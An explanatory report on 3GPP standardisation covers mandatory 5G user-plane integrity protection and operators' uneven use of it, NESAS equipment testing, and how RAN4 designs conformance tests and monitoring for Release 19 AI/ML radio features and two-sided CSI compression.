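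At its meeting from 30 June to 3 July, the plenary of TSG SA approved a change request brought by five operators and Siemens. Rupprecht (2020), in *5G release 16 without mandatory full rate integrity protection*, had called the earlier May meeting the last chance to fix the problem. From Release 16, phones that connect to standalone 5G networks must support integrity protection at every speed they can reach. According to 3GPP's *LS on mandatory support of full rate user plane integrity protection* (2020), the requirement would extend to other 5G arrangements from Release 17.

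Two companies could block a protection in a working group, but only for seven weeks, because its supporters were the vendors' customers and were important enough to take it to the plenary. Phone users had no part in the decision, although academics had in effect done research on their behalf. A safety feature that no large buyer wanted might well have stayed blocked.

The correction also came late, 14 years after the earliest 3GPP documents Rupprecht found that describe missing integrity protection as a possible security problem, and more than two years after he and his colleagues reported their first attack. But 3GPP changed the rule about five months after the second attack became public, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

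4G took longer to allow integrity protection for user data. Vodafone proposed changing "shall not" to "may" in 3GPP's *Addition of User Plane Integrity Protection to LTE* (2021), and the Release 19 version of the 4G security specification has clauses on how to protect user data. But the 2021 draft did not require phones to support the protection, and adding an option to a specification does not change phones and base stations already in use.

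### Required to support, required to use, and switched on

The 2020 rule requires manufacturers to build integrity protection into phones but does not require operators to use it. 3GPP's *CR to 33.501* (2020), a draft of the change, describes protection of user data as "optional to use". The version the security group discussed in May also had a note about disabling the protection "only by exception". Samsung called the wording unclear, and Nokia said it contradicted other rules. The July draft does not contain the note.

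A phone that supports integrity protection for user data applies it only when the network instructs it to. The core network sends the base station a policy for each data connection, and the base station must follow that policy and instruct the phone accordingly. A network can therefore comply with the standard without ever using integrity protection for user data.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, recorded the messages between a phone and the standalone 5G networks of three Chinese operators in Beijing. Their results allow a comparison between protections that operators must use and ones they may leave off. (Signalling means the messages that set up and manage a connection, as opposed to the user's own data.)

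| Protection in 5G | Must equipment support it? | Must operators use it? | Operators using it, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of signalling | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Encryption of signalling to the base station | Yes | No | 3 |
| Encryption of signalling to the core network | Yes | No | 1 |
| Encryption of user data | Yes | No | 1 |
| Integrity of user data | Yes | No | 0 |

All three operators used the compulsory protection, while some optional ones were used by all three and others by none. This suggests that making a protection compulsory increases its use, but the compulsory protection also adds little overhead, because signalling is a small part of traffic, and operators need it to keep their own networks working. The researchers also used a Samsung S20, which went on sale before the July 2020 decision. If the phone supported integrity protection only at 64 kilobits per second, the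 operators had little reason to switch that protection on.

Two studies in Spain found similar gaps. *European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles et al., 2023) tested two operators in six cities and found encryption of user data almost everywhere but integrity protection "completely missing". All of those networks relied on a 4G core, so the Release 16 rule for standalone networks did not apply. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim et al., 2024) tested three private standalone networks belonging to a large operator. None used the optional encryption of signalling to the base station. A mandatory safeguard, meant to stop attackers from tampering with a phone's list of security features, was weak in all three, so making a protection compulsory does not guarantee that it works.

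The evidence on today's standalone networks is thinner. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on drones controlled over 5G, says that operators often disable integrity protection for user data, mainly to save processing power, but it mentions this only in passing and cites earlier work for it. Rupprecht had hoped for better in 2020. In *5G with Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection (to support)!* he quoted a GSMA meeting whose participants unanimously wanted the protection available in devices and networks "regardless of the potential performance drawbacks". Operators apparently wanted the option more than they wanted to use it, though those that sponsored the change may not be the ones that researchers measured.

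Release 13 had earlier added optional integrity protection to GPRS, the service that GEA-1 was designed for. The current 5G architecture specification, 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0*, has a rule based on the assumption that nobody deployed this protection.

Even when an operator switches the protection on, it covers only the radio link. Data travelling from the base station to the core network needs separate protection, which operators may omit if the equipment is in a "secure environment", according to *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (2025). That exception makes sense for equipment in a locked building, but less sense for newer designs that split a base station across different sites, where physical security is infeasible according to *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026).

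6G gives 3GPP another chance to decide whether to require both encryption and integrity protection. A draft 3GPP study (2025) looks at algorithms that do both together, which could weaken the old argument about processing overhead. But the study also covers how phones and networks would negotiate "encryption and/or integrity protection", so 6G may keep the option to leave one off.

### Testing the equipment that operators buy

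An operator that buys a base station cannot easily tell whether its security features work, so 3GPP writes security assurance specifications, which contain requirements for network equipment and tests to check whether equipment meets them. TS 33.117 is a general catalogue, and companion documents, such as TS 33.511 for 5G base stations, cover particular products.

Montsecure's *5G Network*, an online guide to 5G security, lists one of these tests for the AMF, the part of the core network that registers phones. A phone that wants to connect sends a list of the security algorithms it supports. One possible entry is a "null" algorithm, which gives no protection at all. If a faulty AMF accepts an invalid or insecure list, the user's traffic may be at risk without the operator knowing. A laboratory could test for this fault roughly as follows:

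- Statement: the AMF shall reject a registration request if the phone's list of security algorithms is invalid or unacceptable.
- Precondition: the AMF is running with its normal settings, and the tester has a simulated phone that can send it any list.
- Test steps: the tester sends one request that lists no encryption algorithms and another that lists no integrity algorithms, and records each reply.
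- Expected result: the AMF rejects both requests.
- Evidence: the laboratory keeps a recording of the messages, along with the AMF's software version and settings.

A second laboratory could repeat this test and should get the same result, since the AMF either rejects the request or doesn't. Nobody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. But the test can detect only faults that somebody has already thought of.

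GSMA uses 3GPP's tests in its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme, or NESAS, which the two organisations defined together. An auditor first examines how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products. The manufacturer then declares that a particular product was built that way, and a laboratory checks the declaration, runs the relevant 3GPP tests and writes a report. According to GSMA (2023), GSMA appoints the auditors and authorises the laboratories, and the industry funds the scheme.

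The scheme is still active. The security company NCC Group (2026) renewed its position as an auditor in June. It was one of only two auditors when GSMA appointed it in 2022. The laboratory atsec lists a May 2026 evaluation of a Huawei network management product.

This is more independent than letting manufacturers test their own equipment, but GSMA represents the operators who buy the equipment, not the people who use the network. Operators have good reason to want equipment that works as advertised, but less reason to want a test that would force them to spend money on their own networks.

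NESAS is also voluntary, so its effect depends on whether buyers or governments require it. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS)* presents it as a baseline for use alongside other mechanisms. GSMA, which owns the scheme, also promotes it to regulators as a source of clear guidance, but that doesn't show that any particular government relies on the results. Passing would not settle a government's doubts about a supplier such as Huawei, because those doubts are partly about what the supplier might do later under pressure from its home state.

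The larger gap is that NESAS evaluates products, whereas the measurements in China and Spain found protections missing from live networks. A base station could pass every test of integrity protection and then run for years with it switched off. To ensure the protection is used, a regulator would have to require operators to turn it on, for example through their spectrum licences. Checking would take fairly little equipment and time, since Nie and colleagues needed only one phone, commercial test software and three days of recordings.

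## Whether an AI component can be tested without seeing inside it

A laboratory can test whether an AMF rejects an insecure registration request because 3GPP has specified the correct reply. Nobody specifies a trained model's behaviour in that way. Engineers choose a structure and train it on examples, and its behaviour then depends on thousands or millions of numbers from which a reader can learn very little. Companies also treat their models as trade secrets, so a phone maker would be reluctant to give one even to a laboratory that could interpret it.

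3GPP tests its first AI features for the radio link by measuring the model's output, without examining the model itself. Release 19 does this for one-sided models, which run wholly in the phone or wholly in the network. Models split between the two are harder, because two companies' halves have to match. The approach is sound when a laboratory can measure the right answer. But the tests 3GPP had agreed by early 2026 check much less than RAN4, the group that writes them, intended.

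### Three jobs for a model

3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (TR 38.843) came under change control in December 2023, and Release 19 turned part of it into binding specifications. *38.300v19.3.0*, 3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network, lists three features that AI is meant to improve: beam management, channel state information (CSI) prediction and positioning.

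Beam management matters most at very high frequencies, where a base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams and has to find the one that best reaches a given phone. In the older method, the base station transmits on every beam in turn, and the phone measures them all and reports the strongest. This uses time and radio capacity, and the base station has to repeat it as the phone moves. With AI, the phone measures only a few beams and a model predicts the strongest beam in the full set. A model can also use past measurements to predict which beam will be best a moment later.

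A phone regularly sends channel state information (CSI), which the base station uses to aim its signal, but the channel changes slightly before the base station acts on the report. In four milliseconds, a phone moving at 30 km/h travels about 3 cm. At 2 GHz that is over a fifth of a wavelength, enough to change how the signal's echoes add up. The older method, "sample and hold", keeps using the last measurement. In CSI prediction, the model instead uses a series of recent measurements to predict the channel at the moment the base station will transmit.

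A phone can work out its position from the arrival times of signals from several base stations. The result is wrong when a wall or a machine blocks the direct path and the phone times a reflection instead. A reflection that arrives 30 nanoseconds late makes the base station seem 9 metres further away. A positioning model takes in the whole pattern of echoes and outputs either a position or a better estimate of a measurement used to calculate it, such as the arrival time of the direct signal.

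All three jobs have a right answer that someone can in principle measure: the strongest beam, the channel four milliseconds later, or the phone's true location. Testers can therefore judge whether a prediction was good without knowing how the model reached it.

### Predicting 32 beams from eight

Qualcomm's *AI-ML BM* (2025), a paper for RAN4's August 2025 meeting, simulates beam prediction in a dense city. The base station has 32 beams, pointing in eight horizontal directions at four vertical angles. The phone measures eight of them, and a model predicts the strongest of the 32, which saves three-quarters of the measurements.

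| What counts as success | Without measurement error | With measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks the strongest beam | 78% | 64–71% |
| The strongest beam is among the model's top three | 96% | 91–94% |
| The chosen beam is within 1 dB of the strongest | 87% | 72–81% |
| The chosen beam is within 3 dB of the strongest | 95% | 85–91% |
| The chosen beam is within 5 dB of the strongest | 97% | 92–95% |

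The ranges in the last column come from two different assumptions about how errors in the phone's radio circuits affect its two antenna ports.

A random guess would find the strongest beam about 3% of the time, so the model is clearly useful. Its score depends on how success is defined. Suppose the strongest beam reaches the phone at −80 dBm and the model picks one that arrives at −82 dBm. The model has picked the wrong beam, but the phone loses only about a third of the signal power, and the user probably won't notice. A 3 dB margin would count a beam as correct even if the phone lost half the power.

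RAN4 therefore decided to accept beams that are nearly as good as the best one. In 3GPP's *WF on [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025), a draft record of its November meeting, the group agreed that when the phone reports only which beam it predicts, the chosen beam must be within X dB of the best one in at least Y% of cases. If the phone also reports a predicted signal strength, the requirement instead covers the accuracy of that prediction. The group left X and Y to be set later, based on simulations.

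Those two numbers will determine how demanding the test is. Several companies warned that a large X would loosen the requirement enough to reduce the feature's value, according to 3GPP's *Rel-19 AI/ML ad-hoc meeting minutes* (2026). Another weakness of the metric is that it counts all failures equally. With a 3 dB margin, a beam that is 4 dB too weak counts as one failure, and so does a beam that barely reaches the phone. This is tolerable for a phone because the network can search for a better beam, but it would be a serious flaw in a safety test, where the worst few cases often matter more than the success rate.

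### Turning "it works" into a pass mark

RAN4 set out its principles in 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025). Twenty-one companies and institutes put their names to the draft, including rival chip makers, a test equipment maker and a Korean testing laboratory. The draft's stated aim is to avoid a device that can "pass the test but perform poorly in the field".

RAN4 considered two kinds of test. One would check that a phone runs a particular model properly, which would require 3GPP to specify a model for comparison. The other would check that the feature reaches a minimum level of performance, whichever model it uses. The Release 19 tests are of the second kind.

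When an older method already has a performance requirement, RAN4 uses that performance as the baseline for the AI method's output. It then only has to ask whether the new method is at least as good as the old one, and doesn't have to define a good model in the abstract. When no requirement exists, RAN4 can write a new one. Phones must also keep meeting the existing requirements for their ordinary measurements while they use AI.

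CSI prediction is the clearest example. Apple pointed out in a 3GPP discussion in early 2025 that RAN4 could use γ, a ratio from its existing tests. To calculate γ, the laboratory measures how much data gets through when the base station aims its signal as the phone recommends, then divides that by how much gets through when the base station aims at random. If random aiming delivers 10 megabits per second and following the phone's predictions delivers 22, γ is 2.2.

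RAN4 agreed on that pass mark in February 2026, according to 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026). The group had decided how to set it the previous November. Companies would simulate their own designs, and RAN4 would take the worst result that was no worse than sample and hold, the older method, without removing outliers. Any company whose simulated design at least matched sample and hold could therefore expect to pass.

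The test protects users from AI features that make a phone perform worse, but passing it does not show that AI makes the phone perform much better. A phone that used no AI might come close to passing. The GSM group that averaged companies' proposals in 2014 also settled on a lenient standard. Consensus produces such results because a stricter pass mark would have required some members to vote for a requirement that kept their own products off the market. Operators can still compare phones and ask for more than the minimum.

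RAN4 also had to set the test conditions. By default it uses a "static scenario", in which the signal-to-noise ratio and the statistical description of the channel stay the same throughout, although individual echoes still vary at random. It uses a non-static scenario, such as a phone moving from an open street into a building, only if a particular feature needs it.

The signals can be synthetic, generated from a mathematical model of a radio channel, or replayed from measurements in real networks. RAN4 chose synthetic channels as its starting point. Different laboratories can generate the same synthetic channel, whereas a recording from one city may not represent conditions in another. However, 3GPP publishes its channel models, and developers commonly use them to produce training data. Each test draws new random values, so a phone can't pass by storing the answers, but its model can still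 be fitted too closely to synthetic channels. The draft allows the group to check, for each feature, whether synthetic signals can reliably test models trained on real ones.

### From the laboratory to the street

RAN4's main defence against such specialists is to test for generalisation, meaning whether a model still works in conditions it was not trained for. The laboratory runs several tests with different channels but gives the phone the same configuration each time, so the phone gets no hint from the network about which test it is in. The draft lists many conditions the tests could vary, including the phone's speed, the carrier frequency, the base station's antennas, and whether the phone is indoors.

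The tests agreed for CSI prediction vary rather little. The original condition has echoes spread over about 30 nanoseconds. In February RAN4 added one with a 300-nanosecond spread and a different echo pattern, which is a real change in surroundings. But both conditions have a maximum Doppler shift of 20 Hz, which at 2 GHz corresponds to about 11 km/h, roughly jogging speed. CSI reports become outdated because phones move, so speed seems the most important thing to vary. A model that predicts well at jogging speed but badly at car speed could pass both tests.

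Beam prediction is harder to test because the phone has to receive signals from realistic directions. RAN4 plans to use a sealed chamber with four probes, which are antennas that simulate the phone's surroundings. One of 3GPP's standard channel models for a city street has 24 clusters of echoes. In November the group adopted a simplified version as its baseline, with six clusters that all reach the phone from the same vertical angle.

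Only one company had compared the simplified channel with the original by the February meeting. Its results suggested that a phone could do better in the test than in the field, although one proposal in the minutes was to accept the difference. Apple doubted that the chamber could provide enough randomness to support any accuracy requirement. Qualcomm proposed setting the requirement at the worse of the two results from the simulated city and the channel in the chamber. RAN4 agreed to turn the phone to a new position between runs and pool the results. It postponed its conclusion on the channel until the next meeting.

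The laboratory also has difficulty establishing the correct answer. It knows what each probe transmits, but the strength of a beam at the phone's receiver depends on the phone's own antennas and circuits. RAN4 therefore agreed to treat the phone's own measurement, taken when the signal is strong, as the approximate truth. This means the phone supplies both the prediction and the figure used to check it. Qualcomm warned that errors in the radio circuits may persist even with a strong signal. Separate tests of how accurately phones measure signal strength limit how wrong that figure can be, and cheating this way would take some effort. Still, the arrangement would be unsuitable for a safety test, in which the manufacturer might have a reason to misreport the answer.

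### What the tests leave out

RAN4 decided not to study requirements for training unless 3GPP defined a training procedure, which it has not done. The same rule applies to collecting training data and transferring models to phones. Companies train their models in advance on their own computers, so training involves no 3GPP signalling for test equipment to observe.

This position is defensible because rules about training would quickly go out of date and would expose trade secrets, and because a company that trains carelessly should produce a model that does badly in the tests. But the tests will catch careless training only if they cover the conditions in which it affects performance. If a company had trained its model without data from fast-moving phones, an inspector who looked at the training set would notice, but a test at jogging speed would not reveal it.

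RAN4 has also left some things untested that it could test from the outside. Release 19 lets a model predict how the best beam will change over time, but in November the group agreed to write tests only for predictions of other beams at the same moment. Because predictions over time would have no test, it also saw no point in setting a relative accuracy requirement for them.

In February, engineers from Qualcomm and Ericsson discussed whether the positioning test, for phones that calculate their own position, should simulate three or four cells. Ericsson's delegate said that four would give better accuracy. Qualcomm's delegate replied that they were not testing accuracy, and Ericsson's agreed that they were "only testing delay". A phone that located its owner in the wrong building would therefore pass if it reported the position quickly enough.

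RAN4 probably has practical reasons for testing delay instead of accuracy. An accuracy test needs a channel that changes with position as it would in a real building, and a positioning model trained for one factory may be useless in another. The older delay tests already existed and needed few changes. But the group had said it wanted to avoid exactly this outcome. Under time pressure, it ended up testing delay, which is easy to measure in a laboratory, when it should have tested accuracy, which is the reason for using AI.

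### After the phone is sold

A phone undergoes conformance testing before it goes on sale. Its AI model may then encounter new conditions for years, and the manufacturer may replace the model in a software update. 3GPP addresses this with procedures it calls life-cycle management. Under functionality-based management, the network turns a feature such as beam prediction on or off, and the phone selects the model for it. Under model-based management, the phone and the network use a shared identifier for each model, so the network can instruct the phone to switch models.

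For beam prediction in the phone, the procedures in 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG*, a draft for the September 2025 radio plenary, work by functionality:

1. The base station sends the phone a configuration that identifies the beams to measure and the beams to predict. It can add an "associated ID", a 24-bit label for the way its beams are arranged.
2. The phone checks whether it has a suitable model and reports that the feature is applicable or inapplicable. If the model is still loading, the phone reports "inapplicable" and sends an update once it is ready.
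3. If the feature is applicable, the phone can start making predictions and reporting them.
4. If the predictions turn out to be poor, the base station can withdraw the configuration and give the phone an ordinary one without AI.

The associated ID, a label the operator can provide for cells, deals with one common cause of failure. A phone maker can train a model on data from cells with a given ID and expect similar beams wherever the phone encounters that ID again. If the operator doesn't provide an ID, the phone maker decides how its phones judge whether a model is suitable. Release 19 has no way for the network to tell a phone that its judgement was wrong and should change.

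Going back to the older method, which engineers call fallback, is the best safeguard in the arrangement. The base station can do it without insight into the model or co-operation from its manufacturer. If the phone keeps running the model, it may waste some battery, but a prediction that the base station no longer uses can't misdirect the signal. Fallback works here because the model's output has no effect on the signal unless the base station uses it, and because a tried alternative is ready to take over.

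The network still needs a way to detect when it should fall back. A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it, because conditions no longer resemble its training data. Engineers call this data drift. For example, a new office block could change the echoes in a street while the base station's beams and their label stayed the same. To detect drift, a phone could occasionally measure all 32 beams and compare the strongest with the model's prediction. If the model was right in 78 of 100 checks last year but only 50 of 100 now, the network would have good reason to turn it off.

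RAN4 relies heavily on this kind of monitoring. Its August 2025 draft separates testing an updated model before anyone activates it from monitoring its performance afterwards. Testing beforehand protects users from a bad update, but it could require new laboratory work for every update on every type of phone. Monitoring afterwards is cheaper and also catches drift, but some users experience the failure first. RAN4 gave priority to monitoring afterwards and wrote that it could establish reliable and testable monitoring for all cases.

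The 3GPP group has dropped most of the requirements it considered for monitoring AI features. For CSI prediction, the phone scores its own predictions and sends the score to the network. The score, called squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted channel direction matches the true one. By September 2025 the group had agreed to limit how late these reports could be and, if feasible, to set a requirement for their accuracy. It dropped the delay limit in October, according to 3GPP's *WF on [116bis][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025), and in February it decided against any accuracy metric for monitoring in Release 19. In the same week it rejected a proposal to limit monitoring delay for positioning, partly because the deadline for core requirements had passed.

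A phone can therefore report late or wrong scores without breaking any RAN4 requirement that covers them. The network can still detect when data fails to get through and fall back without using the phone's scores, but it may not be able to determine whether the model or a poor signal caused the failure.

Updates have much the same gap. In November 2025 RAN4 agreed to specify no Release 19 requirements for updating or activating models. 3GPP's *WF on [117][107] 6G AI* (2025), a draft from the same meeting that marks its text on this point as tentative, sets out three opportunities to test a phone:

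| When | Where | Position in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the phone goes on sale | Testing laboratory | Same as existing conformance tests |
| After sale, before a new AI function becomes active | Manufacturer's or testing laboratory, still undecided | For further study in 6G |
| After the new function becomes active | Live network | Not yet introduced in Release 19; for further study in 6G |

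A manufacturer could thus pass the laboratory test with one model and later send out another without having to retest under RAN4's Release 19 AI requirements. An honest manufacturer would presumably run its own checks, because a bad update would annoy its customers. The choice of laboratory in the middle row matters because, if manufacturers test their own updates, nobody independent confirms that the new model meets the same pass mark.

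### Who may see the data

Training and monitoring both need data from phones, but chip makers and operators want different things. A chip maker training a model for its phones wants measurements from many real networks, but may not want operators to see data that could reveal how its receivers work. Operators carry the data and supply the radio signals it comes from, so they want to know what leaves their networks and have some control over it. They also have their own models to train.

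Release 19 gives the network control over the measurements for models in the phone. According to 3GPP, a phone can ask to start or stop collecting data and can name the configurations it prefers, but it measures only what the network has configured. This leaves open the harder question of how the data reaches the company that trains the model, and who can read it on the way. A forum copy of the Release 20 work item, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface enhancements*, left data collection to a later checkpoint.

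Models in the network also involve users, because the network can train them on data that phones log. A phone that supports this logging has at least 64 kilobytes of memory for the log, which holds the cell's identity, the identifiers of beams and the strength of each beam. The phone can signal to the network when the log is full or its battery is low, and the network then retrieves the log.

When beams are narrow, a record of which one a phone receives most strongly shows roughly where the phone is. In Qualcomm's simulation, neighbouring beams are 15 degrees apart horizontally. If a phone 100 metres from the base station has a clear view of it, the strongest beam places the phone within a strip about 26 metres wide. A sequence of such records could show which street someone walked down. RAN2, the group that designs the signalling, discussed whether users would have to consent and agreed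 to refer the question to SA3, the security group. It did so at the meeting where it declared its own part of the work complete.

### Models elsewhere in the network

Operators also use AI in the core network and in the systems that manage the network, where monitoring is often easier. For example, the core network's network data analytics function (NWDAF) can predict how busy part of the network will be. If it predicts a load of 70% for the next hour and the load turns out to be 90%, the operator can see an hour later that the prediction was off by 20 percentage points. The prediction and the measured load both come from the operator's own systems, so the operator does not have to rely on a phone's assessment of its own performance.

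For management systems, 3GPP has the specification TS 28.105, which ETSI publishes in Europe as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). It includes services for bringing a model into the network, controlling its deployment, monitoring its performance and raising alarms (*AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, 2025). An operator could set an alarm for a drop in accuracy, much as it would for an overheating power supply.

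Several 3GPP groups have worked on AI at the same time and have not always used the same terms. 3GPP (2025) has a draft study on the problem, TR 22.850, *Study on 3GPP AI/ML Consistency Alignment*. The word "testing", for example, can cause confusion. In TR 38.843, "AI/ML model testing" is the last stage of training, when developers try a finished model on data it has not seen. RAN4's draft adds a note that the term does not apply to performance or conformance tests. A buyer who read that a supplier had completed "model testing" might reasonably think a laboratory had checked the product, when the supplier had only checked its own model.

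### Features before tests

3GPP finished the AI features well before the tests for them. 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025), a draft for the March 2025 plenary, listed the core part as due that September and the performance part as 0% complete and due in March 2026. By September 2025, the groups responsible for signalling had declared their work complete, while the performance part was 25% complete and still due in March 2026.

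A month before that deadline, RAN4 had set a pass mark for CSI prediction but had not settled the values of X and Y in the beam test or the channel for the chamber. 3G4G's blog post *3GPP Release 19 Description and Summary of Work Items* (April 2026) describes Release 19 as recently concluded, but drafts of the AI tests were still circulating in May.

Some delay is normal, since engineers can't write a test for a feature that keeps changing. RAN4 also had to invent test methods, and its members submitted dozens of papers on the subject for a single meeting in August 2025. But the order of work gives companies little reason to hurry with difficult tests. Once the core specification is complete, they can build and sell the feature, and they lose nothing if a test is missing. This order also means that a requirement can be left out if it isn't agreed before the core part closes, as happened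 with the proposed limits on positioning monitoring.

The 6G study is to build on the 5G framework in TR 38.843 where appropriate, according to 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026). It could fill some of the gaps, because RAN4 has at least proposed to study tests of updated models and monitoring in live networks. The radio plenary could avoid another release in which the feature is finished before its tests by refusing to close the core part of an AI feature until RAN4 has agreed how to test it.

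## Whether separately trained models can be made to work together

Release 19's tests can assess a phone's AI by its output because the whole model is in the phone. Compression of channel state information (CSI) is harder to test because the model is split between the phone and the base station. An encoder in the phone compresses the channel report into a few bits, and a decoder in the base station rebuilds the report from them. Usually different companies build the encoder and decoder, and neither wants to show the other its design. 3GPP studied the feature in Releases 18 and 19 and is now writing it into Release 20. *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements*, from the test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, describes it as the only two-sided AI feature 3GPP is currently considering.

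Separately trained halves of a model can work together with little loss of accuracy. But to test them reliably, companies have had to agree on far more than a message format, including the training data.

### Sixty-four bits with no fixed meaning

RAN4 studied a base station with 32 antenna ports, which are inputs it can drive separately, and divided the radio band into 13 slices. For each port in each slice, the phone uses two numbers to describe the strength and timing of the signal it requests. A full report therefore contains 2 × 13 × 32 = 832 numbers. The study stored each in 32 bits, for a total of 26,624 bits. The encoder reduces the report to 32 numbers and rounds each to one of four levels, which takes two bits, so the phone sends 64 bits.

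This is a reduction of 416 to 1, but that overstates the benefit of AI, because no phone would send the full report at that precision. 5G phones already compress their reports using a codebook, a set of patterns written into the standard. The phone picks the patterns that best fit the channel and sends their index numbers, and the base station looks them up. Any phone works with any base station because both have the same codebook.

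An AI encoder and decoder have no such codebook. Engineers run many example channels through the pair and adjust both models until the decoder's output resembles the encoder's input. This produces a code that only those two models share. If the engineers started again from different random values, they would get another code that worked about as well but was incompatible with the first. Rohde & Schwarz compares the process to compressing video for broadcast, but video standards specify what the compressed bits mean, so a television maker can build a decoder without seeing the broadcaster's encoder.

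The two companies could solve this by training both halves together. A Nokia article, *Network-first Separate Training with Raw Dataset Sharing* (2023), objects that this forces them to disclose their models and exposes the system to adversarial attacks. Joint training would also be a lot of work, since ten encoder designs and five decoder designs make 50 pairs, and a change to one decoder could require ten new training sessions.

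### How to score a reconstruction

3GPP's usual measure of accuracy is squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS), which phones also use to score their own CSI predictions. If *v* is the direction the phone measured and *w* the decoder's reconstruction, then:

SGCS = |*v* · *w*|² / (|*v*|² × |*w*|²)

The dot means conjugating one of the two lists of complex numbers, multiplying the lists entry by entry, and adding the results. Dividing by the squared lengths makes the result depend only on direction.

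Suppose the true direction is (1, 0) and the decoder produces (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the score is 0.8² = 0.64. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one at right angles to the true direction scores 0. If the signal has only one good path to the phone, a score of 0.64 means that a base station aiming with this reconstruction delivers 64% of the power it could have delivered with perfect information.

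Companies average the score over the slices of the band and over many channels, which can hide bad failures. An average of 0.64, for example, can come from one channel at 0.98 and another at 0.30. The moderator of a discussion in RAN1, the radio-signal group, therefore proposed that companies exchange scores at chosen percentiles as well as the average, according to 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025).

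### Whose decoder the laboratory should use

A laboratory testing a phone's encoder needs a decoder to interpret the 64 bits. RAN4 considered four sources for the decoder, and 3GPP compares them in the August 2025 draft that also sets out RAN4's general testing principles.

| Who supplies the test decoder | Work for 3GPP | What the phone maker knows about it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone maker | Low | Everything | The phone may work well only with that decoder |
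| A network vendor | Low | Depends on what the vendor shares | A good phone may fail because of a poor decoder |
| 3GPP, which specifies it in full | Highest | Everything | Members must agree on every detail |
| The test-equipment maker, following a specification | High | Part of it | Two laboratories may get different results |

A decoder from the phone maker would make the test easy to pass, because the company could tune its encoder and decoder to each other. A network vendor's decoder would be more realistic, but there are several vendors, and a laboratory might need to test each phone against all their decoders. It would also have to check that each decoder was good enough for a satisfactory phone to pass.

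RAN4 therefore concentrated on two options, a fully specified decoder and one that test-equipment makers build themselves. In both cases, a phone that passes works with the test decoder, but the base stations it later connects to may use different ones.

### What happened when companies swapped models

For the feasibility study, companies simulated the same kind of dense city, with base stations 200 metres apart. In the simulations, 80% of the phones were indoors at walking pace, and the rest moved outdoors at 30 km/h. Each company generated its own channel data, trained an encoder and a decoder, and uploaded its files to a shared folder. RAN4 then froze some of the decoders so nobody could change them, and companies trained new encoders to work with those decoders.

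In one part of the study, RAN4 froze three decoders with low, medium and high average scores, each trained on a single company's data. Other companies trained working encoders for these decoders, but the scores varied by as much as 30 to 50% depending on whose data they used. All the companies had followed the same written assumptions about the city, so those assumptions evidently allowed them to produce quite different data.

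RAN4 then combined data from MediaTek, Ericsson, vivo, OPPO and Nokia into a mixed dataset and froze a decoder trained on it.

| Decoder trained on | Encoder trained on | Tested on | Variation in SGCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's data | Companies' own data | Various datasets | As much as 30–50% |
| Mixed data | Mixed data | Mixed data | −2% to +1.4% |
| Mixed data | Companies' own data | Mixed data | About ±4%, or ±1.5% without an outlier |
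| Mixed data | Companies' own data | Companies' own data | −40% to +13%, or about −8% to +5% without an outlier |

Whether a pass mark is useful depends on these differences. Suppose the pass mark is 0.75 and a typical encoder scores 0.80. If scores vary by 2%, that encoder gets at least 0.78 and passes. If they can fall by 40%, it might get 0.48 and fail because of the data the laboratory happened to use.

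The most encouraging result is that phone makers could train on their own data and still get similar scores, provided the decoder and the test data were shared. Scores varied widely when companies also tested on their own data, but part of that variation probably reflects the difficulty of the test sets, since some simulated channels are harder to compress than others.

Leaving out an outlier is reasonable in a feasibility study, where a company may have made a mistake. In a conformance test, though, the laboratory is supposed to find an encoder that scores 40% below the average.

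To study decoders built by test-equipment makers, RAN4 froze an encoder. Companies trained their own decoders to match it, then trained new encoders against those decoders. Every company's encoder worked with every other company's decoder. When all the training used mixed data, scores stayed within about 1.5% of the average. When some companies trained the encoder on their own data, their scores stayed within about 3% on the mixed test set and 5% on their own.

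However, all of these decoders had the same structure, and RAN4 did not investigate differing structures. It concluded that test-equipment makers could build the decoder only if 3GPP fully specified its structure and everyone used the same dataset. The makers would then have little left to decide, so the result would be close to a decoder that 3GPP specifies in full.

A frozen decoder can also work better with some phone designs than with others. Companies tried three smaller encoders with a decoder from Samsung. Most found that a small transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) and a small convolutional network (a type common in image processing) worked well. Many saw lower scores with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler type. Most companies found that the perceptron did better if they trained the decoder alongside several kinds of encoder. RAN4 wanted its test to leave companies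 free to choose their own designs, but acknowledged that this might not be fully possible.

The study measured whether companies' scores agreed, deliberately leaving out how high the scores were. It is good evidence that a test can be repeatable, but it does not test whether the feature is worth having.

### Three ways to train a matching pair

A phone maker cannot learn from a test decoder how to match the decoder in a particular operator's base stations. RAN1 has worked on three ways to achieve this match, which differ in how much the standard specifies and how much information companies have to share with each other.

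- **Reference model:** 3GPP publishes a complete encoder and decoder, including all of their parameters (the numbers that training sets). A phone maker trains its own encoder to work with the published decoder, and a network vendor trains its own decoder to work with the published encoder. Neither has to tell the other anything.
- **Parameter exchange:** 3GPP publishes only the structure of an encoder. The network vendor trains an encoder with that structure alongside its own decoder, then sends the parameters to the phone maker, which uses them to develop its own encoder. The vendor reveals a working encoder that matches its decoder, but not the decoder itself.
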